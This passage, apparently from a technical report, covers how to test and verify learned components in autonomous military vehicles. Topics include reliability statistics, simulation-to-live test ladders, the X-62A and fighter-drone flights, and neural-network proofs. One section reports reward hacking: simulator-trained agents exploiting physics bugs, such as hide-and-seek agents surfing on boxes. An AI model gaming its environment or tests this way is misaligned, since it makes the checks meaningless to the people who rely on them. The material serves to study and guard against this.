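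The usage profile needs its own evidence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that existing test cases often do not match the frequencies of conditions in use, and a record of use may be short. Suppose the army logs 100 encounters on the supply road, and six of them occur in the condition where the detector fails 16 percent of the time. The true share of such encounters could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 percent, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 2 percent. More tests of the detector would not settle whether it meets a 1 percent limit, but a longer log might. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by calculating the final claim over a range of possible profiles, so a short log leads to a wider range in the result.

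### When testing takes centuries

These calculations give impractically long test times when a failure could kill many people. The common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

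Testing takes less time for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can try ten inputs a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. Testing at that rate does not shorten the wait for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second in service, or for a detector that processes video.

Building several versions of a program and letting them vote does not avoid the problem, because, as Butler and Finelli show, testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run them for a century and probably never see it happen. In an experiment Butler and Finelli describe,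 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. There is the same reason to doubt that three voting detectors trained on the same road images fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

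$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000, and only one chance in ten on another 9,000. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. The aviation requirement is still reasonable because, by one estimate, a system that met it would have about one chance in ten of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

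In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, then $R = 1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

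without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. That only shows that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 percent, the researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones objected to the small fleet, arguing that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In reply, Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Data from a fleet that large can show whether an earlier decision was right, and Waymo's road record is evidence of this kind, but nobody has such evidence before the first vehicles are approved.

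### Ways to need fewer trials

Designers take safety precautions, so an assessor usually has some reason to trust a vehicle before testing it. In Bayesian inference, the assessor states this belief as a probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on details the assessor assumed without justification.

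Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target $\epsilon$. Among all the distributions that fit this statement, the method finds the one least favourable to the claim. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most $p$, which is higher than $\epsilon$. In the worst case, the system either just meets the target or only just breaks the claim, where tests have most trouble telling the difference. After $n$ trials without failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then

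$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the original figure. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, the truck's testers need 83 trials instead of 299 to support a claim of 99 percent if they are already 90 percent sure that the detector reaches 99.9 percent. If they are only 50 percent sure, they need 326, slightly more than the 299 required with no prior knowledge.

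The method is only as reliable as the evidence for $\theta$, and 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement over humans is a lot to assume before the first test drive. A good development process does not easily justify that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all $n$ systems produced by a process have succeeded, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a learning-assurance process with two successes, that is three in four. Zhao and colleagues look for the prior confidence mainly in simple safety subsystems without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the truck, such a subsystem might be a radar that stops it before any large object, regardless of the detector's output.

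The conservative method also requires much more testing after a failure. Supporting a claim of about four deaths per billion miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, even with 90 percent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a common uniform prior. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the target $\epsilon$, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

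#### Counting lesser events

Testers can also count events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries and crashes. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would match the human rates. These counts are evidence about deaths only if the ratio of minor to serious events is known and stays the same for the new system. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. A car that avoids almost every parking scrape but doesn't recognise a stationary fire engine would have far fewer crashes per death.

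Disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over from the automation, are a particularly poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues explain that nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, while some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. Drivers may also pay less attention as the automation improves, so the count can fall because they miss more of the dangerous moments. Counting hard braking would mislead the truck's testers in a similar way, since the truck brakes less often when its detector misses people.

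#### Growth curves

A reliability growth curve plots the failure rate as developers fix the failures they find, then extends the trend. The aim is to use experience with earlier versions as evidence about the latest one. The Department of Defense recommends these curves in its autonomy guidebook for tracking major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions, and for estimating when a system will be good enough.

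The reliability gained by finding and fixing faults diminishes quickly. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, developers had tested for 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to failure data from an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent after six fixes. The curve predicted that the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

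To rely on the prediction, an assessor has to assume that fixes will keep helping at the same pace and that conditions will stay the same. According to the guidebook, most growth models ignore changes in the environment. The first assumption is unreliable even for hand-written code, where a repair can introduce a new fault, and less reliable still for a neural network, because retraining has side effects. A curve fitted to nine successive detectors can't show what the tenth one lost until it fails. Growth curves are useful for planning the next months of testing, but for a safety claim, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for some road testing of each version, since test results count as evidence only for the software that produced them.

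### The assumptions that learned components break

The zero-failure formula assumes that trials are independent, the operational profile is known and the system does not change. Conventional software can violate all three assumptions, but learned components make the violations harder to avoid or even notice.

Trials are rarely independent on a real road. A vehicle that enters a patch of difficult conditions stays there for a while, so failures come in clusters, and Salako and Muhammad describe independence as "only approximate, at best". If testers collect trials in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation $\rho$, a rough equivalent number of independent trials is

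$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2 between encounters on the same day, 300 encounters spread over ten days at 30 a day are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. The reliability the testers can claim drops from 99 percent to roughly 93 percent. In a conventional program, they can often find out what links the failures and vary it, but the detector's failures may be linked by a quality of the light that nobody has identified.

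Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to assessors who doubt that test results are independent. In some of their scenarios, a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with a few, because a long clean run can also occur when a system stays in easy conditions, whereas scattered failures suggest that the trials varied. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become even less confident as clean results accumulate, which makes testing futile.

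The profile is uncertain for any system used outdoors, and an enemy changes it on purpose. Pooled tests still offer some protection. If the overall failure rate is at most $F$, and condition $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of encounters, then the failure rate in that condition satisfies

$$f_i \le \frac{F}{p_i}$$

If $F$ is 1 percent and a condition makes up one encounter in 16, the limit is 16 percent. An enemy who arranges for that condition every time can make the detector fail up to 16 percent of the time. If the condition makes up one encounter in 1,000, the limit is above 100 percent, so the pooled test can't rule out the detector failing every time. A patient enemy will look for failures in the rare conditions, where the testers have the least evidence.

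Freezing the model satisfies the third assumption until somebody retrains it. Strictly, the count of test miles should then restart from zero. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an assessor can carry over from the old version. In their example, the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the old version started with strong independent evidence of its own safety and the new one has only the comparison.

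Despite these faults, the simple calculation is worth doing first. Strigini defends it as a best case. If the evidence can't support a claim even when every trial counts in full, it certainly can't support that claim on a real road.

### What 300, 3,000 or 300,000 trials can support

The table gives the strongest claims at 95 percent confidence, assuming independent trials of a frozen model. Each of the 16 conditions gets an equal number of trials. The last column shows how common a condition must be before pooled results with no failures can establish that its failure rate is at most 10 percent, which matters if an enemy can choose that condition.

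| Trials | Reliability, no failures | Reliability, one failure | Reliability in each of 16 conditions, no failures | Rarest condition limited to 10% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 98.4% | 85% | 1 encounter in 10 |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.84% | 98.4% | 1 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 99.999% | 99.998% | 99.98% | 1 in 10,000 |

A claim that sounds strong for one encounter may still allow many failures across a fleet. If 100 trucks each pass 30 people a day, the fleet has 3,000 encounters a day. After 300 clean trials, testers still can't rule out 30 missed people a day. After 3,000 they can't rule out three a day, and after 300,000 they can't rule out about one a month.

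A well-funded programme might stage 300 live encounters with dummies. That many can justify using the detector where something else will stop the truck if the detector fails, but not letting the truck drive alone among people. Few programmes could stage 3,000 encounters, and none will stage 300,000. A claim of 99.999 percent will therefore almost always refer to performance on stored images or in a simulator, and the testers need separate evidence that the detector performs as well on the road.

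## Moving from simulation to live tests

Suppose the truck's detector has no failures in 300,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians or in 300 live ones. The 300 live encounters are too few to rule out a failure in one real encounter in 200, caused by something the simulator omits. To claim more than 99 percent reliability on the road, the testers need a reason to believe that the simulator's errors are small even where nobody has checked. The stopping-distance formula provides that reason for the brakes, but for the detector they have to replace the simulated parts of the test with real ones, a few at a time.

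### The test ladder

The table shows one way to do this for the truck. The conditions for moving up are invented.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What the team shows before moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The truck's software | Design errors, weak conditions | An explanation for every simulated collision |
| Processor in the loop | Also the truck's computer | Late decisions | Every decision within 0.1 seconds |
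| Hardware in the loop | Also the camera and brake controls | Faulty connections, sensor noise | A safe stop after the loss of any sensor |
| Surrogate vehicle | A pickup with the same equipment and a safety driver | Vibration, dirt, real light | An override that works every time |
| Live test on a closed road | The truck itself | Effects of its weight and camera height | Results within the simulator's stated error |
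| Operational trial | Also the supply unit and its road | Conditions nobody staged | Enough evidence for a decision on fielding |

The second stage matters because a simulation that ignores computing time won't show delays on the truck's own computer. If the detector takes 0.3 seconds longer per image there than on the developers' machines, the truck travels another 3.3 metres at 40 km/h before it brakes. The Department of Defense also warns in its autonomy guidebook that some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so running it faster to save time can make the results less realistic.

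The guidebook recommends alternating between simulation, which is cheaper, and live tests, which are more accurate. Testers first run large batches in simulation and set aside the conditions in which the system almost always succeeds or almost always fails. They then run live tests in the remaining conditions. If a live result contradicts the simulation, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulator or its assumptions, so engineers fix the flaw and repeat the earlier batches. This approach is efficient, but it relies on the simulator alone to set conditions aside, so testers should also make a few live runs in conditions where the system almost always succeeded in simulation.

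A surrogate lets testers try the software on a well-understood vehicle before they risk a new one. For aircraft, the guidebook suggests progressing from simulated physics to a small drone, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the operational aircraft. A surrogate's results apply to the final vehicle only where the two are alike. For example, if a pickup stands in for a larger truck, its camera sits lower, so a person lying in the road looks different in its images.

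Testers can also mix real and simulated parts in one run. In live, virtual and constructive testing, the live parts are real machines and people, the virtual parts are simulators operated by real people, and the constructive parts are simulated people operating simulated systems. For example, the truck might drive along an empty track while a computer adds a pedestrian to its camera images, who can step out two metres ahead without anyone getting hurt. This is a good test of the truck's timing and brakes. However, because the detector is responding to a computer-drawn pedestrian, the run is no better than a simulation as evidence that it recognises real people.

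### Permission one task at a time

The guidebook recommends certifying autonomous systems one task at a time, as armed forces qualify crew members. The truck might first receive permission to follow a crewed vehicle, then to drive alone on a closed road, then to drive among people at 20 km/h, and finally at 40 km/h. For each task, testers write realistic scenarios, break the task into smaller parts and choose measures such as accuracy and completion time. If the evidence for a task is insufficient, they withhold permission for it. According to the guidebook, good scenarios take time to write, and judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

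The comparison with a crew member is imperfect. An examiner who has seen a new driver avoid a standing pedestrian can assume that the driver would also recognise one lying down, but testers can't assume this of the detector. Retraining the detector on night images may also make it worse in daylight, whereas a driver who learns to drive at night doesn't forget how to drive by day. After any retraining, testers should therefore repeat the tests for every task the truck is already permitted to do.

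Certifying tasks one at a time also lets the truck collect real encounters for the next certificate while it does useful work. When the truck follows a crewed vehicle, its detector can run without controlling anything, and engineers can compare the detector's output with what the human driver did.

### Validating the simulator

To validate a simulator, testers recreate live runs in it, with the same positions, speeds, light and dust, and compare the results. For the truck, a good measure is the distance at which the detector first reports a dummy. Distances reveal more than passes and failures, so fewer live runs are needed. In this invented example, the detector has to report a person from at least 40 metres:

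| Condition | Live average | Simulated average | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, clear air | 62 m | 60 m | −2 m |
| Lying down, clear air | 36 m | 45 m | +9 m |
| Standing, dust | 48 m | 39 m | −9 m |
| Lying down, dust | 27 m | 29 m | +2 m |

The simulator's average error is zero, but in two of the four conditions it wrongly predicts whether the detector meets the 40-metre requirement. The error for people lying down in clear air is the dangerous one, because the real detector fails the requirement that the simulated one meets.

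Suppose the testers made ten live runs in each condition, and the distances within a condition had a standard deviation of 6 metres. Each live average is then uncertain by about 4 metres either way. The 9-metre errors are almost certainly real, but the 2-metre errors could be due to chance.

The guidebook advises comparing the spread of results as well as the average. If real distances average 45 metres with a standard deviation of 6, about one run in five falls short of 40 metres. A simulator with the same average but a standard deviation of 1 metre would almost never produce a run that short.

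Once testers find an error, they need to know where it comes from. *Physical AI* (2026) separates errors in how the simulated machine moves from errors in what its sensors report. To check for the first kind, testers send identical commands to the simulated and the real machine. If the simulated truck stops in 12 metres and the real one in 15, the error is in the simulated brakes or road, regardless of how the detector performs. Testers also have to compare complete runs, because small errors can build up when the software reacts to its own earlier decisions.

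The testers should finish by writing down the permitted uses of the simulator. Simulated results for standing people in clear air can count as evidence for a claim about the detector. Results for people lying down cannot count until someone corrects the simulator and checks it against new live runs. In conditions with no live runs, the testers can use the simulator to search for failures but not to show that failures are rare.

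A simulator can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) defines the gap between simulation and reality for a trained model $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $\psi$ is the model's score on a task. The survey also asks whether the models that do best in simulation do best on real hardware. If a simulator scores all ten of the truck's detectors exactly ten points too high, the developers can safely use it to choose the best one, but they can't quote its scores in a safety case.

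### Rendering details and simulator errors

A detector may respond to details that people ignore, such as sensor noise or edge sharpness, so a simulated image that looks real may not be a realistic test. To check for this, engineers can recreate real photographs in the simulator and compare the detector's outputs for each pair. For example, a detector might find the person in 95 of 100 photographs and in 95 of the 100 recreated images. If the five misses in each set come from different scenes, the simulator predicts the average detection rate correctly but not which scenes the detector will miss.

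The other problem is reward hacking. Agents trained in a simulator can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case from 2020 in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. After the researchers fixed one bug that the agents had exploited, the agents found others. The seekers eventually learned to "surf" on boxes to get around the hiders' forts.

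*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows why ordinary validation may miss such errors. The researchers rebuilt a simulator for a four-legged robot as neural networks trained on recorded walking. The networks accurately predicted recordings they had not been trained on but were useless for training a controller. The 10,000 recorded data points included no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling. When the researchers ran the trained controllers in these simulators, at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes ended in a fall. With physics in place of the learned simulator, the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes.

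The failed controllers had also moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original, working controller. A simulator that was accurate where engineers checked it can therefore be wrong in the situations an agent reaches after training. Testers should validate the simulator on the finished agent's behaviour, including some failures, and repeat the check after retraining. They should also test the agent in a different simulator from the one used in training, since an agent that exploits a bug will pass any test that contains the same bug. The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators for another reason, to keep the evaluation separate from the developers' goals.

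### Learned agents in a real fighter

The best-known live tests of agents trained in simulation used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it and make it handle like other aircraft. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that work on air combat agents depends heavily on simulation because data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight at a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, teams then had to take their agents through software simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing and further modelling before the agents flew.

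The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights, in which agents from two programmes flew against simulated opponents. Engineers could switch from one programme's software to the other's in minutes, and one team could update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron says the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations. The team had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

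Skipping that stage was reasonable because the X-62A had protections a small drone would lack. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, and the aircraft had a separate safety trip system, which an official described to Edwards as the key to making rapid changes safely. These protections did not depend on the agent performing well, so the team didn't have to prove each new version safe before trying it.

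DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until the aircraft were that close would probably react too late, so the gradual build-up and preset limits must have provided much of the protection.

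Kohler also reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. Even 21 successful trials of a single system would support a claim of only about 87 percent reliability per flight under the zero-failure formula. The official accounts do not give the number of dogfights or who won them. They also omit how the flights differed from the simulations, which would be the most useful of these details to other testers.

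The agents also had an easier task than a pilot in combat. According to the test pilot's paper, the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The flights provide strong evidence that a learned agent can fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres, but little evidence about whether it could find an enemy who is trying to hide.

In September 2024, engineers used the X-62A to test software that overrides a command if it would break a flight limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The risky commands came from a pilot, so the results are evidence about the limits, not about a learned agent.

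### The fighter drones of 2026

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The two types so far are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Edwards Air Force Base describes their flights with mission software as semi-autonomous, which does not necessarily mean that they use any learned component.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) describes the aircraft as a total loss. The autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and flights resumed in May, according to Defense One (2026). In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force says the episode supports accepting risk in testing rather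 than in operations.

It is better to lose an uncrewed prototype in a test than to discover the fault in a war, but a hardware-in-the-loop test might have found the fault more cheaply. Engineers could at least correct a specific calculation, which they may be unable to do for a neural network.

The other public milestones of 2026 are mostly demonstrations:

- In the spring, operators instead of engineers or test pilots ran every YFQ-44A flight in an exercise at Edwards, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.
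- In July, both types flew in an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, their first outside a formal test environment, reports de Vries (2026), in *Air Force Fighter Drones Fly Their First Exercise Outside the Test Range*.
- In October, an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's drones from the cockpit for the first time, as described by Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*.
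- In November, the drones flew in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics using Shield AI's software, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.
- A YFQ-42A has also fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target, according to a December report by Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

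The missile shot combined live and simulated parts. It showed that the drone can release a real missile from its bay, but not how often the missile would hit, because there was no aircraft to hit. Similarly, when Helfrich praises "an 85% solution" in the Air Force's account of the spring exercise, he is explaining why he prefers speed to perfection, not reporting a measurement.

To show measured performance, the Air Force would have to report, for example, that pilots gave 400 commands to change target, that the drones carried out 392 correctly, and that six of the eight failures happened under jamming. The next opportunity to collect such figures is Emerald Flag, the drones' first large exercise, for which they left Nevada in early December. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes an officer who expects to learn whether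 the radio and the button for designating a target work properly. The Air Force has already ordered both types of drone into production.

### A satellite with few chances to rehearse

The X-62A team could land, change the software and try again the same day. Engineers who test software in orbit get few attempts and have no safety pilot, so they have to find most faults on the ground. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe how they did this for a small satellite. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses where the satellite points. The network had to keep a sensor aimed in a set direction, with its line of sight at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

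The engineers ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten with the satellite's processor in the loop, and eight that also included other hardware. In the ten processor tests, which were more realistic, they found two faults that the simple simulation had missed. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between movements, and there was an error in how the software calculated the pointing commands.

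In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached, as intended. The satellite's orientation mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the simulations, with the largest differences just after big turns. But Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. Matching the starting position is a fair way to validate a simulator, but it is a weaker test of whether engineers could have predicted the flight. They explain that nobody can know the exact starting position days in advance, and that tests before a flight mainly provide trends and expected bounds. Publishing those bounds before the flight and checking whether the satellite stays within them would be a stricter test.

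Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. Their conclusion is convincing for this task, because well-understood mechanics govern how a satellite turns and the network didn't have to interpret images. They skipped the stage in which robots imitate a satellite's motion in a laboratory, mainly because the task involved no sensing or perception. For the truck, whose main difficulty is perception, the equivalent stage would be the most important.

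### From a first success to a failure rate

A single flight can prove that something is possible, or reveal an unexpected kind of failure if it crashes, but it can't give a failure rate. A system that works half the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts ($1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$). If a programme announces only its first success, readers can't tell whether the system fails half the time or almost never.

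To estimate a rate, testers need to count every attempt, including those they abandoned, and record the software version, the conditions and each time a person intervened. Showing 99 percent reliability in each of 16 conditions takes a total of 4,784 failure-free trials. A 16-day exercise with 300 commands a day could supply that many, provided nobody changes the software, but no air force will fire that many missiles to measure how often they hit.

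## Proving properties and enforcing limits in operation

Every trial, simulated or live, tests one input, and the truck will meet many inputs that nobody tested. Engineers have two ways to handle those inputs. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a network has a property for every input in a region. In run-time assurance, they accept that the network may be wrong and add a simpler mechanism to take over before an error does harm. The truck's obstacle detector is a difficult case for both methods.

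### Proving a property of a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Each $\max(0, \cdot)$ term is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose $y$ is a steering command, and the truck may roll over if $y$ exceeds 1.2. A million random tests would produce no value above 1, but they would not rule out a higher value between the tested points.

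The simplest proof method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lie between −1 and 1, so each term is at most 1 and $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.2. The first term reaches 1 only if $x_2 = 0$ and the second only if $x_2 = 1$, so they cannot both reach 1 at once, but tracking the ranges separately does not account for this.

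Straight lines give a tighter bound. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ is never greater than $(z+1)/2$. Replacing both terms with their lines gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = x_1 + \frac{1}{2}$$

The $x_2$ cancels, and the bound falls to 1.5. To finish the proof, engineers split the problem into cases. If both terms are positive, $y = 2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. If only one is positive, $y$ is either $x_1 - x_2$ or $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and both are at most 1. If neither is positive, $y = 0$. The maximum is therefore exactly 1, and the steering command stays within its limit for every input.

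Two ReLUs make four cases, but 300 could make $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Practical tools avoid most of these cases by using bounds to show that some ReLUs are always on or always off in the region, so they don't need to be split into two cases. A tool may still run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early proofs are in *Reluplex* (2017), named after the program that produced them. They concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. As with PYCASX, its developers had explored compressing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes into neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each of the 45 networks had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters,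 but this could not rule out wrong answers in encounters that were not simulated.

The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. For example, they proved for 42 networks that an aircraft directly ahead, within stated ranges, would never lead to the advice "clear of conflict". A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. After the program had split about a tenth of the ReLUs into cases, bounds often settled the rest, which kept the number of cases manageable.

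One result shows why it matters to write the right property. The researchers required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and the program found violations in 35 networks. They later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The program had worked correctly, but the property was stricter than necessary. A property that is too lenient is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to re-examine the property.

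Verification tools have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each ACAS Xu property now has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines case splitting with straight-line bounds like those above. It solved 94 percent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 56 fewer, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

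The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. Some problems require a proof that covers every state of a control system, with two to six state variables and networks of a few thousand parameters. For image networks, the region is usually a tiny neighbourhood around one stored image.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that the organisers could not confirm. The winner had one such result, and another tool had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Rounding can also cause problems, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply proofs that others can check. Until then, an engineer who relies on a proof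 can run two unrelated tools and leave a margin, for example by proving that the steering command stays below 1.1 when the real limit is 1.2. The proof should also cover the version of the network installed on the truck.

### Why "detect every pedestrian" resists proof

To prove that the detector reports every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Nobody has such a formula, and if engineers had one, they could use it as the detector.

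Engineers therefore prove something narrower. They take a stored image $z^0$ in which the detector finds a person, and try to prove that it still finds that person in every image $z$ with

$$|z_j - z_j^0| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } j$$

The competition includes a problem of this kind for a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and at least one of the network's boxes must still identify the same object after small changes to the pixels.

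Such a proof rules out some brittleness, but it covers very little of the variation in what a camera sees on the road. Several of the competition's image problems allow each pixel to change by only one or two brightness levels out of 255. If a man in an orange coat moves one pixel to the left, pixels at the edge of his coat may change by 100 levels, so a proof about one video frame does not extend to the next. Another set of problems describes camera movement directly but allows shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the truck travels in about a millionth of a second at 40 km/h.

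A more promising approach uses a second network, a generator, to produce images from a few numbers. In one competition problem, these numbers are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. The verifier tries to prove that the distance predicted from the image stays close to the distance requested, for every combination of inputs within small ranges. These inputs are much closer to the terms used in an operating envelope. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a man carrying a mattress if the generator never draws one.

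Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. Proofs don't justify using a detector that misses more people. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of the competition's networks trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels classified 83.5 percent of images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable for 66 percent. A similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels was correct on 57 percent, with proofs for 35 percent.

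Proofs are more useful for parts of the truck with few inputs. If the steering component received five numbers instead of an image, engineers might be able to prove that it never commands a sharp turn at high speed. The Department of Defense likewise warns in its autonomy guidebook that formal verification may not suit behaviour that depends on complex interactions with the physical world.

### A monitor, a switching rule and a backup

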